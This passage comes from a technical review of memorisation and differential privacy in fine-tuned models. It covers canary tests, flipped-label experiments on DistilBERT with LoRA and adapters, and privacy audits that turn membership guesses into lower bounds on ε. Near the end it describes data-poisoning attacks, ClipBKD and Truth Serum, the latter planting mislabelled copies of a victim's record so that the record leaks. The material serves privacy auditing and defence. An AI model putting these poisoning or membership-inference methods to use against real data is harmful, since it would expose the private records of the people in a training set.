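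The membership test in the same study is also hard to interpret. Most AUCs were around 0.35, and the researchers took lower values to mean better privacy. But an attacker could reverse every guess and reach 0.65, slightly more than the 0.62 that the guarantee allows at ε = 0.5. This suggests that the two groups of texts differed in some way besides membership or that the test was faulty.

### Different leakage at the same budget

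In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found much clearer leakage under private fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train Llama-2 models on TOFU, a collection of invented author profiles, then asked the models which genre each author writes in. They ran 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate in each setting, adjusting the noise to give every combination the same ε. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement on unseen text.

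At ε = 8, some of the 7-billion-parameter models named the right genre for over 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. The choice of settings mattered far more than the random seed. Guessing cannot explain such a gap between models with the same training data, even though a genre is easier to guess than a random code. Average memorisation also rose as ε increased from 1 to 16.

These results show that ε = 8 is not always enough in practice. They are still consistent with the guarantee, because the researchers had expanded the dataset fourfold by paraphrasing. Each fact therefore appeared in several records, and its combined budget was at least 32.

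Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates tended to increase memorisation. Developers often choose such settings because they improve a private model's performance at a fixed ε. Hu and colleagues conclude that a regulator cannot test one model at ε = 8 and approve every model with ε ≤ 8. Another model with a smaller ε but different settings could leak more.

### Why weak budgets often seem to suffice

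Clipping is probably part of the explanation, since it shrinks the large gradients of improbable secrets more than those of typical text. Li and colleagues got their best results with a clipping limit so low that it shrank almost every gradient. Each example then has about the same influence on the model, so the secret no longer has more than typical text.

Clipping alone does not prevent leakage. Mitchell and colleagues, using stronger canaries, still measured considerable leakage in runs that clipped gradients but added no noise. Some kinds of clipping also do not help. Downey and colleagues used a gradient limit in all their runs, including those where the model memorised all 50 sentences. In ordinary training, such a limit normally applies to the gradient of the whole batch, so it does not stop one example from dominating.

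Noise can hide a secret that appears rarely. Suppose each record has a 1% chance of entering each of 1,000 batches, and the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit C. One record enters about ten batches, so it can shift the model by at most about 10C. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the noise in any one direction adds up to about 32C. This is enough to hide the record's effect, while patterns shared by thousands of records remain detectable.

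An early experiment with images fits this account. In *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018), a network trained at ε = 20 could not memorise random noise but learned to classify real photographs with slightly lower accuracy. In a second test, every user's records had the same random label. Private training blocked this pattern at first, but the network learned it once the researchers made it more common. The genres in TOFU were not rare either, since they were part of what the model was supposed to learn.

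But noise alone cannot explain the result with 256 copies. In the example above, 256 copies that all push the model in the same direction could move it by 2,560C, or 80 times the noise. An attacker who knew that direction would easily detect them.

Private models also learn less in general. In Downey and colleagues' experiment, the loss on ordinary text was 3.78 with DP at ε = 8 and 3.50 without it, so some of the protection may have come from the model learning less overall. This is unlikely to be the main reason in every experiment, because the keyboard model outperformed its predecessor and GPT-2 learned most of the restaurant task.

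The tests may also have missed some memorisation. After ordinary training with 32 examples of each ending, DistilGPT2 produced none of the 50 endings, yet their average negative log-likelihood was 4.12, compared with 5.54 in the private model, which was trained with 256 examples of each. The private model was worse at all text, but only by 0.28, which explains only part of the gap. The ordinary model had therefore probably memorised something that counting endings could not detect, and the private model may have too. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem with a membership attack. It was right only about 60% of the time even on unprotected models, so its failure on a private model would be weak evidence that the model had not memorised its training data.

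More sensitive measurements can reveal an effect of ε. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) reports training 240 private image classifiers with ε from 1 to 50 and measuring memorisation of the 500 most memorised images. The average score rose with ε but stayed far below the theoretical limit.

Poor sensitivity doesn't fully explain these results. Li and colleagues used exposure, a more sensitive measure than extraction, and still found nothing above chance with ten copies. Che and colleagues measured the change in probability directly in Pythia-410m and found almost none with eight copies at ε = 16. In those models, private training prevented nearly all memorisation of the planted secrets. Other secrets might be easier to memorise, and Panda and colleagues warn that developers will keep underestimating leakage unless they design better canaries.

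## Mislabelled examples as canaries in text classifiers

A text classifier outputs only a probability for each label, so a tester cannot plant a phone number and check whether the classifier completes it. But the classifier can still memorise which label a particular text had in the training data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) defined label memorisation as how much training on an example raises the probability that the model predicts the example's recorded label. Zhang and colleagues later adapted this definition. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the increase exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

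Correctly labelled examples rarely have high memorisation scores, because the model can usually learn their labels from the rest of the data. Feldman proved that average memorisation over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on unseen data. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, DistilBERT labels 91.3% of unseen film reviews correctly, so even if it got every training review right, average memorisation would be only 8.7 percentage points. Memorisation can be much higher for a review with a flipped label. A model that never trained on that review predicts the wrong label about 8.7% of the time, and memorising the flip could raise this by up to 91 points.

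Training on a review can lower its loss much more if its label has been flipped than if the label is correct. Suppose training on a correctly labelled review raises the probability of its label from 95% to 98%. The loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02, a change that ordinary variation between reviews easily hides. If training on a flipped review raises the probability of the wrong label from 5% to 60%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.5. A loss of 0.5 is still higher than that of most unseen reviews with correct labels, so the tester has to compare flipped training reviews with flipped unseen ones.

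The flips also need to be random, because a classifier could learn a consistent pattern, such as flipped labels on every review of one film, without memorising any single review.

### Why accurate models memorise some labels

Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate models fit even wrong labels, which seems useless. Real data is a mixture of many subpopulations, some common and many rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain some of them exactly once. For example, it might contain a single film review written in verse. Memorising that review helps if about one review in n is in verse, because the classifier will encounter more of them, but it is useless if such reviews are far rarer. One example is not enough to tell which is the case, so a learner that ignores all one-off examples also loses the useful ones.

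Feldman's main theorem puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the data. Feldman considers a case with n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a model that fails to fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

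The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a dataset has few wrong labels and only one review in verse, that review's recorded label is the best guess, so the learner should memorise it even though it may be wrong. *Memorisation in machine learning* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) describes mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable, during training, from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

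But Feldman makes an exception for wrong labels in common subpopulations, where the other examples reveal the correct label and memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful. Most randomly flipped film reviews are of this kind. If an enthusiastic review is labelled "negative", thousands of similar reviews are still labelled "positive". The theory therefore doesn't imply that a good classifier must memorise the flipped labels. A fine-tuning method that ignores flipped labels on typical reviews may still memorise unusual reviews, so testing for that requires planting unusual reviews as well.

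In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang looked for these effects in image classifiers. They estimated memorisation much as Zhang and colleagues later did, training 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the images. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the images that scored at least 0.3 reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size reduced it by 2.6.

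They also searched for pairs in which memorising one training image helped the model classify one test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Without the training images from these pairs, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Much of the memorisation was therefore useful, and the useful and useless kinds occurred together, as Feldman had argued.

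One of their side experiments seems relevant to fine-tuning methods that train only a few layers. When they retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network on random subsets, 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. However, the earlier layers had already trained on every image and its label, including those left out of each subset. The result shows that the earlier layers do most of the memorising when they can, but not that a last layer is unable to memorise. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, a method that learned its features without labels almost never reproduced a planted wrong label, which is better evidence that a last layer memorises little.

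Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy, and Feldman's model suggests that the loss is greater for small groups. With 5,000 subpopulations, capping memorisation at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error when there are 50,000 examples and about 3.5 when there are 10,000. If a dataset combines two groups like these, the cap lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

### Flipped labels in DistilBERT

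Ma and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuned language models in November 2024. Their models were small and are now dated, but few studies have run the same wrong-label test on full fine-tuning, LoRA and adapters, with and without DP.

They trained models to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative and, using half of the QNLI training set, to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They fine-tuned DistilBERT in full, with LoRA at rank 8, with adapters that had a bottleneck of 32, and with (IA)³. They also fine-tuned the larger BERT-base in full. Training lasted three passes over the data, or five for adapters. For private training, they used privacy budgets of ε = 1, 4 and 8. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary task.

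| Method | IMDb, no DP | IMDb, ε = 1 | IMDb, ε = 4 | IMDb, ε = 8 | QNLI, no DP | QNLI, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, full | 92.3% | – | 81.1% | – | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| DistilBERT, full | 91.3% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 86.2% | 76.4% |
| DistilBERT, LoRA | 90.7% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 76.0% |
| DistilBERT, adapters | 87.6% | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.6% | 82.0% | 63.6% |
| DistilBERT, (IA)³ | 90.1% | – | – | – | – | – |

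LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning throughout and was faster. On IMDb, a private pass over the data took 698 seconds with LoRA and 1,667 seconds with full fine-tuning.

Ma and colleagues' membership test used only the loss. Without DP, its AUC over the whole IMDb dataset was 0.59 for full fine-tuning, 0.52 for LoRA and 0.53 for adapters. BERT-base leaked more than DistilBERT. If the test covered all 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, chance variation among the reviews could shift these AUCs by only about 0.005. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, since the paper reports no repeat runs. In the study of clinical notes, changing only the seed moved an AUC by almost 0.06.

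The flipped labels gave a clearer contrast between full fine-tuning and the PEFT methods. With full fine-tuning, the model predicted the flipped label for 20% of the mislabelled IMDb training reviews after the first pass and for over 45% after the last. On QNLI, this share reached 60%. With LoRA it stayed low on IMDb, and with all the PEFT methods it stayed below 40% on QNLI.

Subtracting the error rate on unseen examples from these shares gives rough estimates of label memorisation. For full fine-tuning, the estimate is at least 0.36 on IMDb (45% minus 8.7%) and about 0.46 on QNLI (60% minus 13.8%). For LoRA on QNLI, it is at most about 0.25. So the fully fine-tuned models memorised a good part of the wrong labels within three passes. The difference between methods is less certain, because each share comes from 30 examples. On QNLI, 60% is 18 examples and "below 40%" is at most 11. That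 gap could be due to chance, although the difference on IMDb is in the same direction.

The AUC comparing the 30 flipped training examples with the 30 flipped test examples followed the same order. It was high for full fine-tuning without DP on both datasets and much lower for LoRA and adapters. This comparison is even less precise, because with 30 examples in each group, an AUC from 0.35 to 0.65 is compatible with no memorisation. Ma and colleagues also took the two groups from the existing training and test sets instead of randomly splitting a single pool.

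### Why LoRA and adapters memorised fewer flips

The obvious explanation is that PEFT methods have too little capacity to memorise, and research on noisy labels offers some support for this. In *CleaR*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) found that PEFT's limited capacity makes it difficult for it to memorise wrong labels, but that wrong labels interfere more with what it learns from the correct ones. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the rank limits how many wrong labels LoRA can fit.

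However, these studies address a different situation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes experiments with 20% to 60% of the labels wrong, which would be 5,000 to 15,000 labels on a dataset the size of IMDb. Ma and colleagues flipped 30 labels, and it seems very unlikely that LoRA's 147,456 low-rank parameters lacked the capacity to store 30 bits.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by enlarging the LoRA matrices and the adapters to about 9.4 million trainable parameters. Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 480 hardly changed its AUC on either dataset. Widening the adapter's bottleneck from 32 to 512 raised its AUC on QNLI from 0.58 to 0.71, but on IMDb the AUC fluctuated without a clear trend. They conclude that the number of parameters cannot be the only explanation, and that the location of the new parameters in the network may also matter. LoRA changed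 the attention layers, while the adapters were in the feedforward layers.

The result for LoRA may simply reflect how the software scales the low-rank change AB. LoRA software usually multiplies AB by α/r, where r is the rank and the user chooses α. Ma and colleagues list α = 16 for rank 8, which gives a multiplier of 2. If they left α at 16 for rank 480, the multiplier fell to 0.03, and the larger matrices would have had much less effect on the model than their size suggests.

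The adapters may also have been trained with DistilBERT's classification layers frozen at their random starting values. The adapters' listed parameter count, unlike LoRA's, does not include these layers, although those layers may have been trained and just not counted. Freezing them would help explain why the adapters had the lowest accuracy in every column where they appear, and a model that learns less overall will also memorise fewer flips.

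The length of training may also matter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes earlier work in which BERT, trained on noisy labels, first fitted the general pattern, then settled, and only later memorised the noise. Three passes may have been enough for full fine-tuning to reach the memorisation phase, but not for LoRA. LoRA's accuracy on the flipped reviews was still low when training stopped, and the experiment does not show whether it would have stayed low after ten passes.

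### Does differential privacy work less well with PEFT?

With DP, the AUC on the flipped examples fell for every method. Over the whole IMDb dataset, the AUC for full fine-tuning fell from 0.59 to 0.50 at ε = 8. The DP guarantee allows an AUC of almost 1 at that budget, so it did not require this drop.

At ε = 1, the privacy guarantee limits how many flipped labels the model can reproduce. The cap on recovering a guessable secret applies here, with the model's ordinary error rate as the chance of guessing a flipped label. DistilBERT trained at ε = 1 misclassifies 16.4% of unseen reviews, so on average it can reproduce at most 45% of the flipped labels. At ε = 4, the cap is about 98%.

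Ma and colleagues make the surprising claim that DP is less effective with PEFT. Adding DP lowered the AUC less for LoRA and adapters than for full fine-tuning, both over the whole dataset and on the flipped examples. On QNLI with DP, LoRA and adapters even had slightly higher AUCs than full fine-tuning.

The drop in AUC is a poor measure of how well DP works, because protection can only lower the AUC to 0.5, the level of random guessing. On IMDb, the AUC for full fine-tuning started 0.09 above that level and fell all the way to it. LoRA started only 0.02 above it and adapters 0.03, so even perfect protection would have produced a smaller drop. For ordinary examples in text classifiers, the AUC is often close to 0.5 to begin with. In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025), attacks on BERT and GPT-2 classifiers hardly worked unless the researchers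 deliberately overfitted the models. The smallest amount of noise they tried almost neutralised the attacks on those overfitted models.

DP does reduce LoRA's leakage when LoRA leaks more without it. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) reports an average attack AUC of 0.95 for LoRA on Enron emails without DP, and 0.52 to 0.58 with it. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) studied text classifiers like those of Ma and colleagues in *Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks*, and found that DP combined with LoRA gave the best protection of the defences they compared.

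The floor does not explain why the private PEFT models ended up slightly above full fine-tuning on QNLI. The comparison is fair for LoRA, since both methods were about 76% accurate, but the difference was small and the runs were not repeated. The adapter result is hard to interpret because the private model was only 63.6% accurate, on a task where guessing gets about half right. A model that has learned so little would normally leak less, but this one also trained for five passes instead of three, at a learning rate about 14 times as high. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports much higher QNLI accuracy for private adapters, 78% to 81% at privacy budgets of 1 and 4, starting from a stronger model.

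For the flipped examples, the claim compares two drops in AUC. If the four AUCs involved were independent, the standard error of the difference between the drops would be about 0.15. The true standard error is probably lower, because all four AUCs are calculated from the same 60 examples, but a moderate difference could still be due to chance.

With the same budget, batch size and number of steps, DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to each parameter, however many there are. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' suggestion that PEFT weakens the noise by concentrating it on fewer parameters. Full fine-tuning has 90 times as many parameters as LoRA here, so its total noise vector is about 9.5 times as long. But an example's clipped gradient has a length of at most C and points in a single direction, and the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of σC in both cases. The extra noise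 lies in other directions, where it makes learning harder but does little to hide that example. LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore give the same privacy guarantee at the same ε.

Their second explanation is that DP-SGD and PEFT both act as regularisers, so adding one to the other brings less benefit. This is plausible, but it would mean that LoRA had already prevented most of the memorisation, not that DP is ineffective. Their third explanation, that the fine-tuning data may overlap with unprotected pretraining data, cannot explain why models memorised the flipped labels, because the researchers created those labels after pretraining.

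The experiment gives fairly good evidence that full fine-tuning memorises wrong labels and some evidence that LoRA memorises fewer in the same number of passes. It gives very little evidence that DP protects LoRA less well. To test that claim, researchers would need to train LoRA without DP until it had memorised a good share of several hundred flipped labels, then measure how many fewer it memorises with DP.

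### From labels to generated text

A flipped label tests whether the model has memorised one output for a given text. To exploit this, an attacker must already have the text, such as a patient's note, and learns only its label or that it was in the training data. The model might also have memorised the note's wording, but a classifier cannot output text.

Language models that generate text can memorise much more than classifiers can. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists label memorisation separately from the exact memorisation of text in language models. On each pass, a classifier learns to predict one label per review, whereas a language model learns to predict every token, up to 256 per review at Ma and colleagues' length limit. Thirty flipped labels contain at most 30 bits of information, about as much as a nine-digit number.

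LoRA's resistance to memorising flipped labels may not extend to secrets in generated text. Noor and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned with LoRA reproduced every email address and phone number that appeared 50 times in the data. Repetition accounts for much of that, but the type of secret probably matters too. Learning the task well works against memorising a flipped label, because the label contradicts the pattern in thousands of other reviews, whereas nothing else in the data contradicts a phone number.

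## Turning membership guesses into a lower bound on the privacy budget

A privacy budget limits how often a membership test can succeed, so a test that succeeds more often than ε allows shows that the true ε is larger. Rearranging the limit TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The companion limit gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and the tester reports whichever bound is larger. A privacy audit measures these rates and calculates the bound from them. If a test identifies 40% of the planted canaries at an FPR of 5%, then ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1, whatever value the developer has claimed.

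The formula requires the true rates, but an experiment only provides estimates of them. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) attacked image classifiers trained at ε = 4 and measured a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2% over 1,000 trials. Putting these rates into the formula gives an ε of 2.1. But an FPR of 0.2% in 1,000 trials means only about two false positives, and chance could have doubled or tripled that number. Auditors therefore use the lower confidence limit for the TPR and the upper one for the FPR. Here the limits are roughly 1.0% and 0.7%, so the audit certifies only that ε is at least 0.31.

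Confidence limits also cap the lower bound on ε that any audit can establish. An attack that made no mistakes in 1,000 trials would give a bound of only 5.6, because a true FPR of almost 0.4% could still produce no false positives.

### Poisoned examples that survive clipping

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) investigated how close DP-SGD comes to leaking as much as its privacy budget permits. They replaced k training examples with k copies of one poisoned example, trained a model, and tested whether they could tell from the model that the poison had been in the training data. Because the privacy budget for replacing k examples is kε, they divided the resulting lower bound by k.

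Most poisoning attacks rely on examples with very large gradients, which clipping shrinks. One attack puts a white square in the corner of some images and changes their labels. On pictures of clothing, it gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even when training clipped gradients but added no noise and so had no privacy guarantee.

The team's own attack, ClipBKD, relies on the direction of the gradient instead of its length. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with weights w and offset b, the gradient with respect to the weights is

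∇ℓ = ℓ′(w · x + b, y) · x,

which is a multiple of the input x. Clipping can shorten this gradient but cannot turn it. Jagielski and colleagues found the direction in which the training inputs vary least, placed the poisoned input along it at a typical length, and gave it the label that the model considered least likely. Ordinary examples hardly move the model in that direction, so even a clipped push remains visible.

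Each test needed 2,000 models. The researchers trained 500 with the poison and 500 without it to choose a threshold, then another 1,000, split the same way, to measure the rates. This was feasible because the models were tiny, with at most two layers on top of the input, and the tasks were simple, such as telling T-shirts from trousers. For a network trained on shopping records at ε = 4, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46 on ε, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary membership attack.

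### How close audits come to the proved budget

The gap between 0.46 and 4 may exist because the proof is too pessimistic or because the attack is too weak. The proof for DP-SGD allows for an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can insert any gradient, but most real attackers see only the finished model. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their attacker these powers one after another. The results below come from different datasets and budgets, so only the general trend is meaningful.

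| What the attacker can do | Proved ε | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
| Query the finished model about an ordinary example | 4 | 0.31 |
| Plant a malicious example and see the model after every step | 2 | 0.25 |
| Also change the planted example at every step | 2 | 0.37 |
| Insert a gradient directly | 1 | 0.3 |
| Also choose all the other training data | 4 | 3.6 |

Seeing every intermediate model helped the attacker only slightly more than seeing the last one. Controlling the whole dataset helped much more. The researchers chose data that the untrained model already labelled perfectly and set the learning rate to zero, so that only the noise could hide the inserted gradient. These settings would not produce a useful model, but the privacy guarantee must hold for them too. Because the audit came so close to 4, better mathematics alone cannot prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD; that would require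 new assumptions about the attacker.

Two years later, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that such an artificial dataset is unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could insert gradients and see every step certified a lower bound on ε of 3.4 for a proved budget of 4, and 5.8 for a budget of 8. An attacker who could plant only images obtained bounds almost as tight on one network architecture at budgets below 10, but much looser bounds on another.

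The result was much weaker with access to only the finished model. The researchers trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it, all at ε = 8, and certified a lower bound of about 1.6 in the best case. On a dataset of random pixels and labels, they certified nothing. Testing only the finished model is the most similar case to a company offering access to a fine-tuned language model, so we should expect audits of such models to give bounds far below the proved budget. The stronger results are more relevant to federated learning, where participants see intermediate models.

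### Why recent audits report μ

Much of the improvement in 2023 came from estimating μ instead of ε. A guarantee stated in terms of μ, the distance between the two bell curves described earlier, is called Gaussian DP, and a smaller μ means stronger privacy. Rearranging the limit that μ sets on the TPR gives

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The auditor uses the same confidence limits as before, then converts μ to ε with

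δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

An example from Nasr and colleagues shows the benefit of estimating μ first. Adding Gaussian noise once, at a level that gives ε = 1 for δ = 10⁻⁵, corresponds to a μ of about 0.25. At an FPR of 23%, the best possible attack then has a TPR of about 31%. The ordinary formula gives ln(0.31/0.23), or about 0.3, which makes the proved ε of 1 look far too pessimistic even though no attack could do better at that FPR. The formula for μ gives 0.25, which converts back to ε = 1.

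To reach ε = 1 with the ordinary formula, the auditor would have to use a threshold at which errors are extremely rare, and measuring such rare errors takes an enormous number of trials. In one test, the ordinary method needed 100 million observations to match the proved budget, while the method based on μ needed 1,000. An auditor who sees every training step can collect an observation from each one, so two training runs can be enough. The μ values for separate steps are easy to combine because their squares add, so 100 steps with μ = 0.1 give a total μ of 1.

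The method requires an additional assumption. It infers rare outcomes from common ones, which works only if the training procedure has the assumed curve. DP-SGD chooses batches at random, which makes its curve only approximately Gaussian, so the researchers computed the curve numerically for complete training runs.

In one experiment, they trained models with clipping but no noise, and certified an ε of 23 at the strictest clipping limit and 41 at the loosest. Counting errors in 1,000 models of each kind could certify only about 6, so the rest comes from the assumed shape of the curve. But the loss on the canary image clearly separated the two groups of models, which is good evidence that clipping alone had not hidden the image.

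### Auditing in a single training run

Training 2,000 large language models is infeasible, and most auditors cannot see the intermediate steps of training. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the many runs with many canaries in one run.

1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. Include all the ordinary examples.
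2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for example by how much its loss fell during training.
4. Guess "trained on" for the canaries with the highest scores and "held out" for those with the lowest. Abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses, v, out of the r guesses made.
6. Find the largest ε that the result rules out at the chosen level of confidence.

The guesses are not independent trials because the canaries share one model. Treating all m canaries as one group would be valid, but the group's budget would be mε, which is useless for an audit. The separate coin flip for each canary makes it possible to avoid grouping them.

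Take one canary, and suppose that the auditor even knows how the other coins landed. Before training, the odds that this canary is in the data are 1 to 1. With δ = 0, differential privacy makes the trained model at most e^ε times as probable under one result of the coin flip as under the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the model are therefore at most e^ε to 1, so the auditor's guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The same argument applies to each canary in turn, whatever the previous coins showed. The number of correct guesses therefore cannot beat a series of independent tosses of a biased coin:

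Pr[v or more correct] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v].

If δ is above 0, the right-hand side grows by at most 2mδ, and usually by much less. Splitting the pool exactly in half is slightly different from flipping a coin for each canary and requires a separate analysis.

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and all are correct. If each guess is right with probability p, this happens with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.9705. Setting e^ε/(e^ε + 1) equal to 0.9705 gives ε ≈ 3.5. A perfect score on 100 guesses therefore gives a lower bound of only about 3.5 at 95% confidence, even if the model has no privacy protection. With 1,000 correct guesses, the bound rises to 5.8.

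| Share of guesses correct | Estimate without confidence limits | Certified by 100 guesses | Certified by 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | No upper limit | 3.5 | 5.8 |

If all r guesses are correct, the certified value is about ln(r/3), so using ten times as many canaries raises it by only 2.3. Certifying ε = 8 would take about 8,900 guesses, all correct, so an auditor with a few hundred canaries cannot show that a claimed budget of 8 is wrong, however badly the training failed to protect privacy.

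The table also shows why abstaining helps. If an auditor with 1,000 canaries guesses on all of them and gets 75% right, the audit certifies a lower bound of 0.98. If the auditor guesses only on the 100 clearest cases and gets 90% right, the bound rises to 1.6. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, and acknowledge that this weakens the stated 95% confidence.

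A test of the method on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples, with the auditor inserting gradients and observing every training step. For proved privacy budgets of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit certified lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

Guessing all 5,000 canaries correctly would have certified a lower bound of 7.4, so the number of canaries does not explain the gap at ε = 8. The gap arises partly because the binomial bound allows for a procedure that leaks equally about every canary. With Gaussian noise, the procedure leaks only a little about most canaries and much more about a few.

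Later audits have tried to learn more from a single training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant that divides the canaries into sets and has the auditor guess which canary from each set was in the training data. The variant's developers found that it gave better estimates. Panda and colleagues' bound of about 1 for a language model trained at ε = 4 also came from a one-run audit.

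### Interference between canaries

Planting many canaries together can make membership harder to guess. Suppose two of them are enthusiastic reviews of the same film, both labelled "negative". If only the first goes into the training data, the model's loss on the second will probably fall too, and the auditor may wrongly guess that the model trained on both. Such errors weaken the bound, but it remains valid because the proof allows the canaries to affect one another.

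In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) developed IBIS, a method for choosing canaries that are easy to detect but have little effect on one another. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how removing a training example would change the model's score on that example (its self-influence) or on another (its cross-influence).

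IBIS first takes the 10,000 training examples with the highest self-influence. It starts with the highest of all, then repeatedly adds the example with the largest ratio of

self-influence / strongest cross-influence from any canary already chosen,

until it has 1,000 canaries. In the second stage, it adjusts the pixels of these images to widen the gap between their scores with and without training on them. A penalty discourages the model's internal representations of different canaries from pointing in similar directions. The researchers justified this penalty with linear regression, where they proved that one canary has no effect on another's loss if the two inputs are orthogonal in a suitable sense.

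On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced measured interference about tenfold and raised the TPR at an FPR of 5% from 11% to 31%. The table compares IBIS with random images, mislabelled images and Metagradient, an earlier method for optimising a set of canaries. The first two columns of results are for models without DP, and the last two show the ε certified for private models on CIFAR-10. All results are averages over 15 runs.

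| Canaries | TPR at 5% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 5% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Certified at ε = 4 | Certified at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 5% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Mislabelled images | 22% | 33% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Metagradient | 15% | – | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| IBIS | 31% | 35% | 0.21 | 0.98 |

Mislabelled images did almost as well as IBIS on CIFAR-100, without the work of designing canaries. When the researchers trained without two techniques that limit memorisation, randomly altering the images and averaging the weights, both kinds of canary reached a TPR of 100% on CIFAR-10. So mislabelled images may be good enough for models that memorise heavily.

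Under DP, IBIS did not clearly outperform Metagradient, but it designed its canaries in about an hour, whereas Metagradient took four or five days. At ε = 4, none of the methods clearly beat random images. The random images' average certified ε of 0.25 is probably noise, since their TPR was no better than guessing. Even at ε = 10, the highest average certified ε was below 1. Auditing a private model from one run and its final outputs therefore remains an unsolved problem, even with better canaries.

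IBIS also still detects canaries much less reliably than many-run audits. With a single optimised canary and 1,288 training runs, the TPR at an FPR of 5% was 72%, compared with 31% for IBIS. The many-run audit took about 170 hours on one graphics processor, and the IBIS audit took 1.3 hours. However, the 72% is for one canary across many models, while the 31% is an average over 1,000 canaries in one model. In Aerni and colleagues' experiments, vulnerability fell quickly after the few most exposed images, so an average over 1,000 canaries might well be lower even without interference.

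All these tests used image classifiers. The first stage of IBIS should be easier to apply to text than the second, because it only selects existing examples, while the second relies on tiny changes that are possible with pixels but not with words.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

In an audit, the auditor plants a poisoned example and then tests whether that same example can be detected from the model. *Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, describes a different use of poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to make other people's records leak more.

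Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain person's record is in a hospital's training data. Without altering that record, the attacker adds several copies of it to the data with a wrong label. If the original is there, its correct label contradicts the copies, and the model has to fit it as an exception. The original then has a larger effect on the model, which makes its presence easier to detect.

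Differential privacy covers every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has tampered with, so a correct guarantee still limits what the model reveals about the victim. Protection that has only been measured is less dependable. A model trained at ε = 8 may leak far less than its budget allows in an ordinary canary test, but the hospital can't infer from that result how much the model would leak if an attacker had contributed to the data.

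### What an audit can and cannot prove

Audits are very good at detecting faulty implementations, even when the auditor doesn't know where the fault lies. If a developer claims ε = 1 and a sound audit certifies a lower bound of 2 with 95% confidence, then either the claim is wrong or the audit has produced an error, which it has at most a 5% chance of doing.

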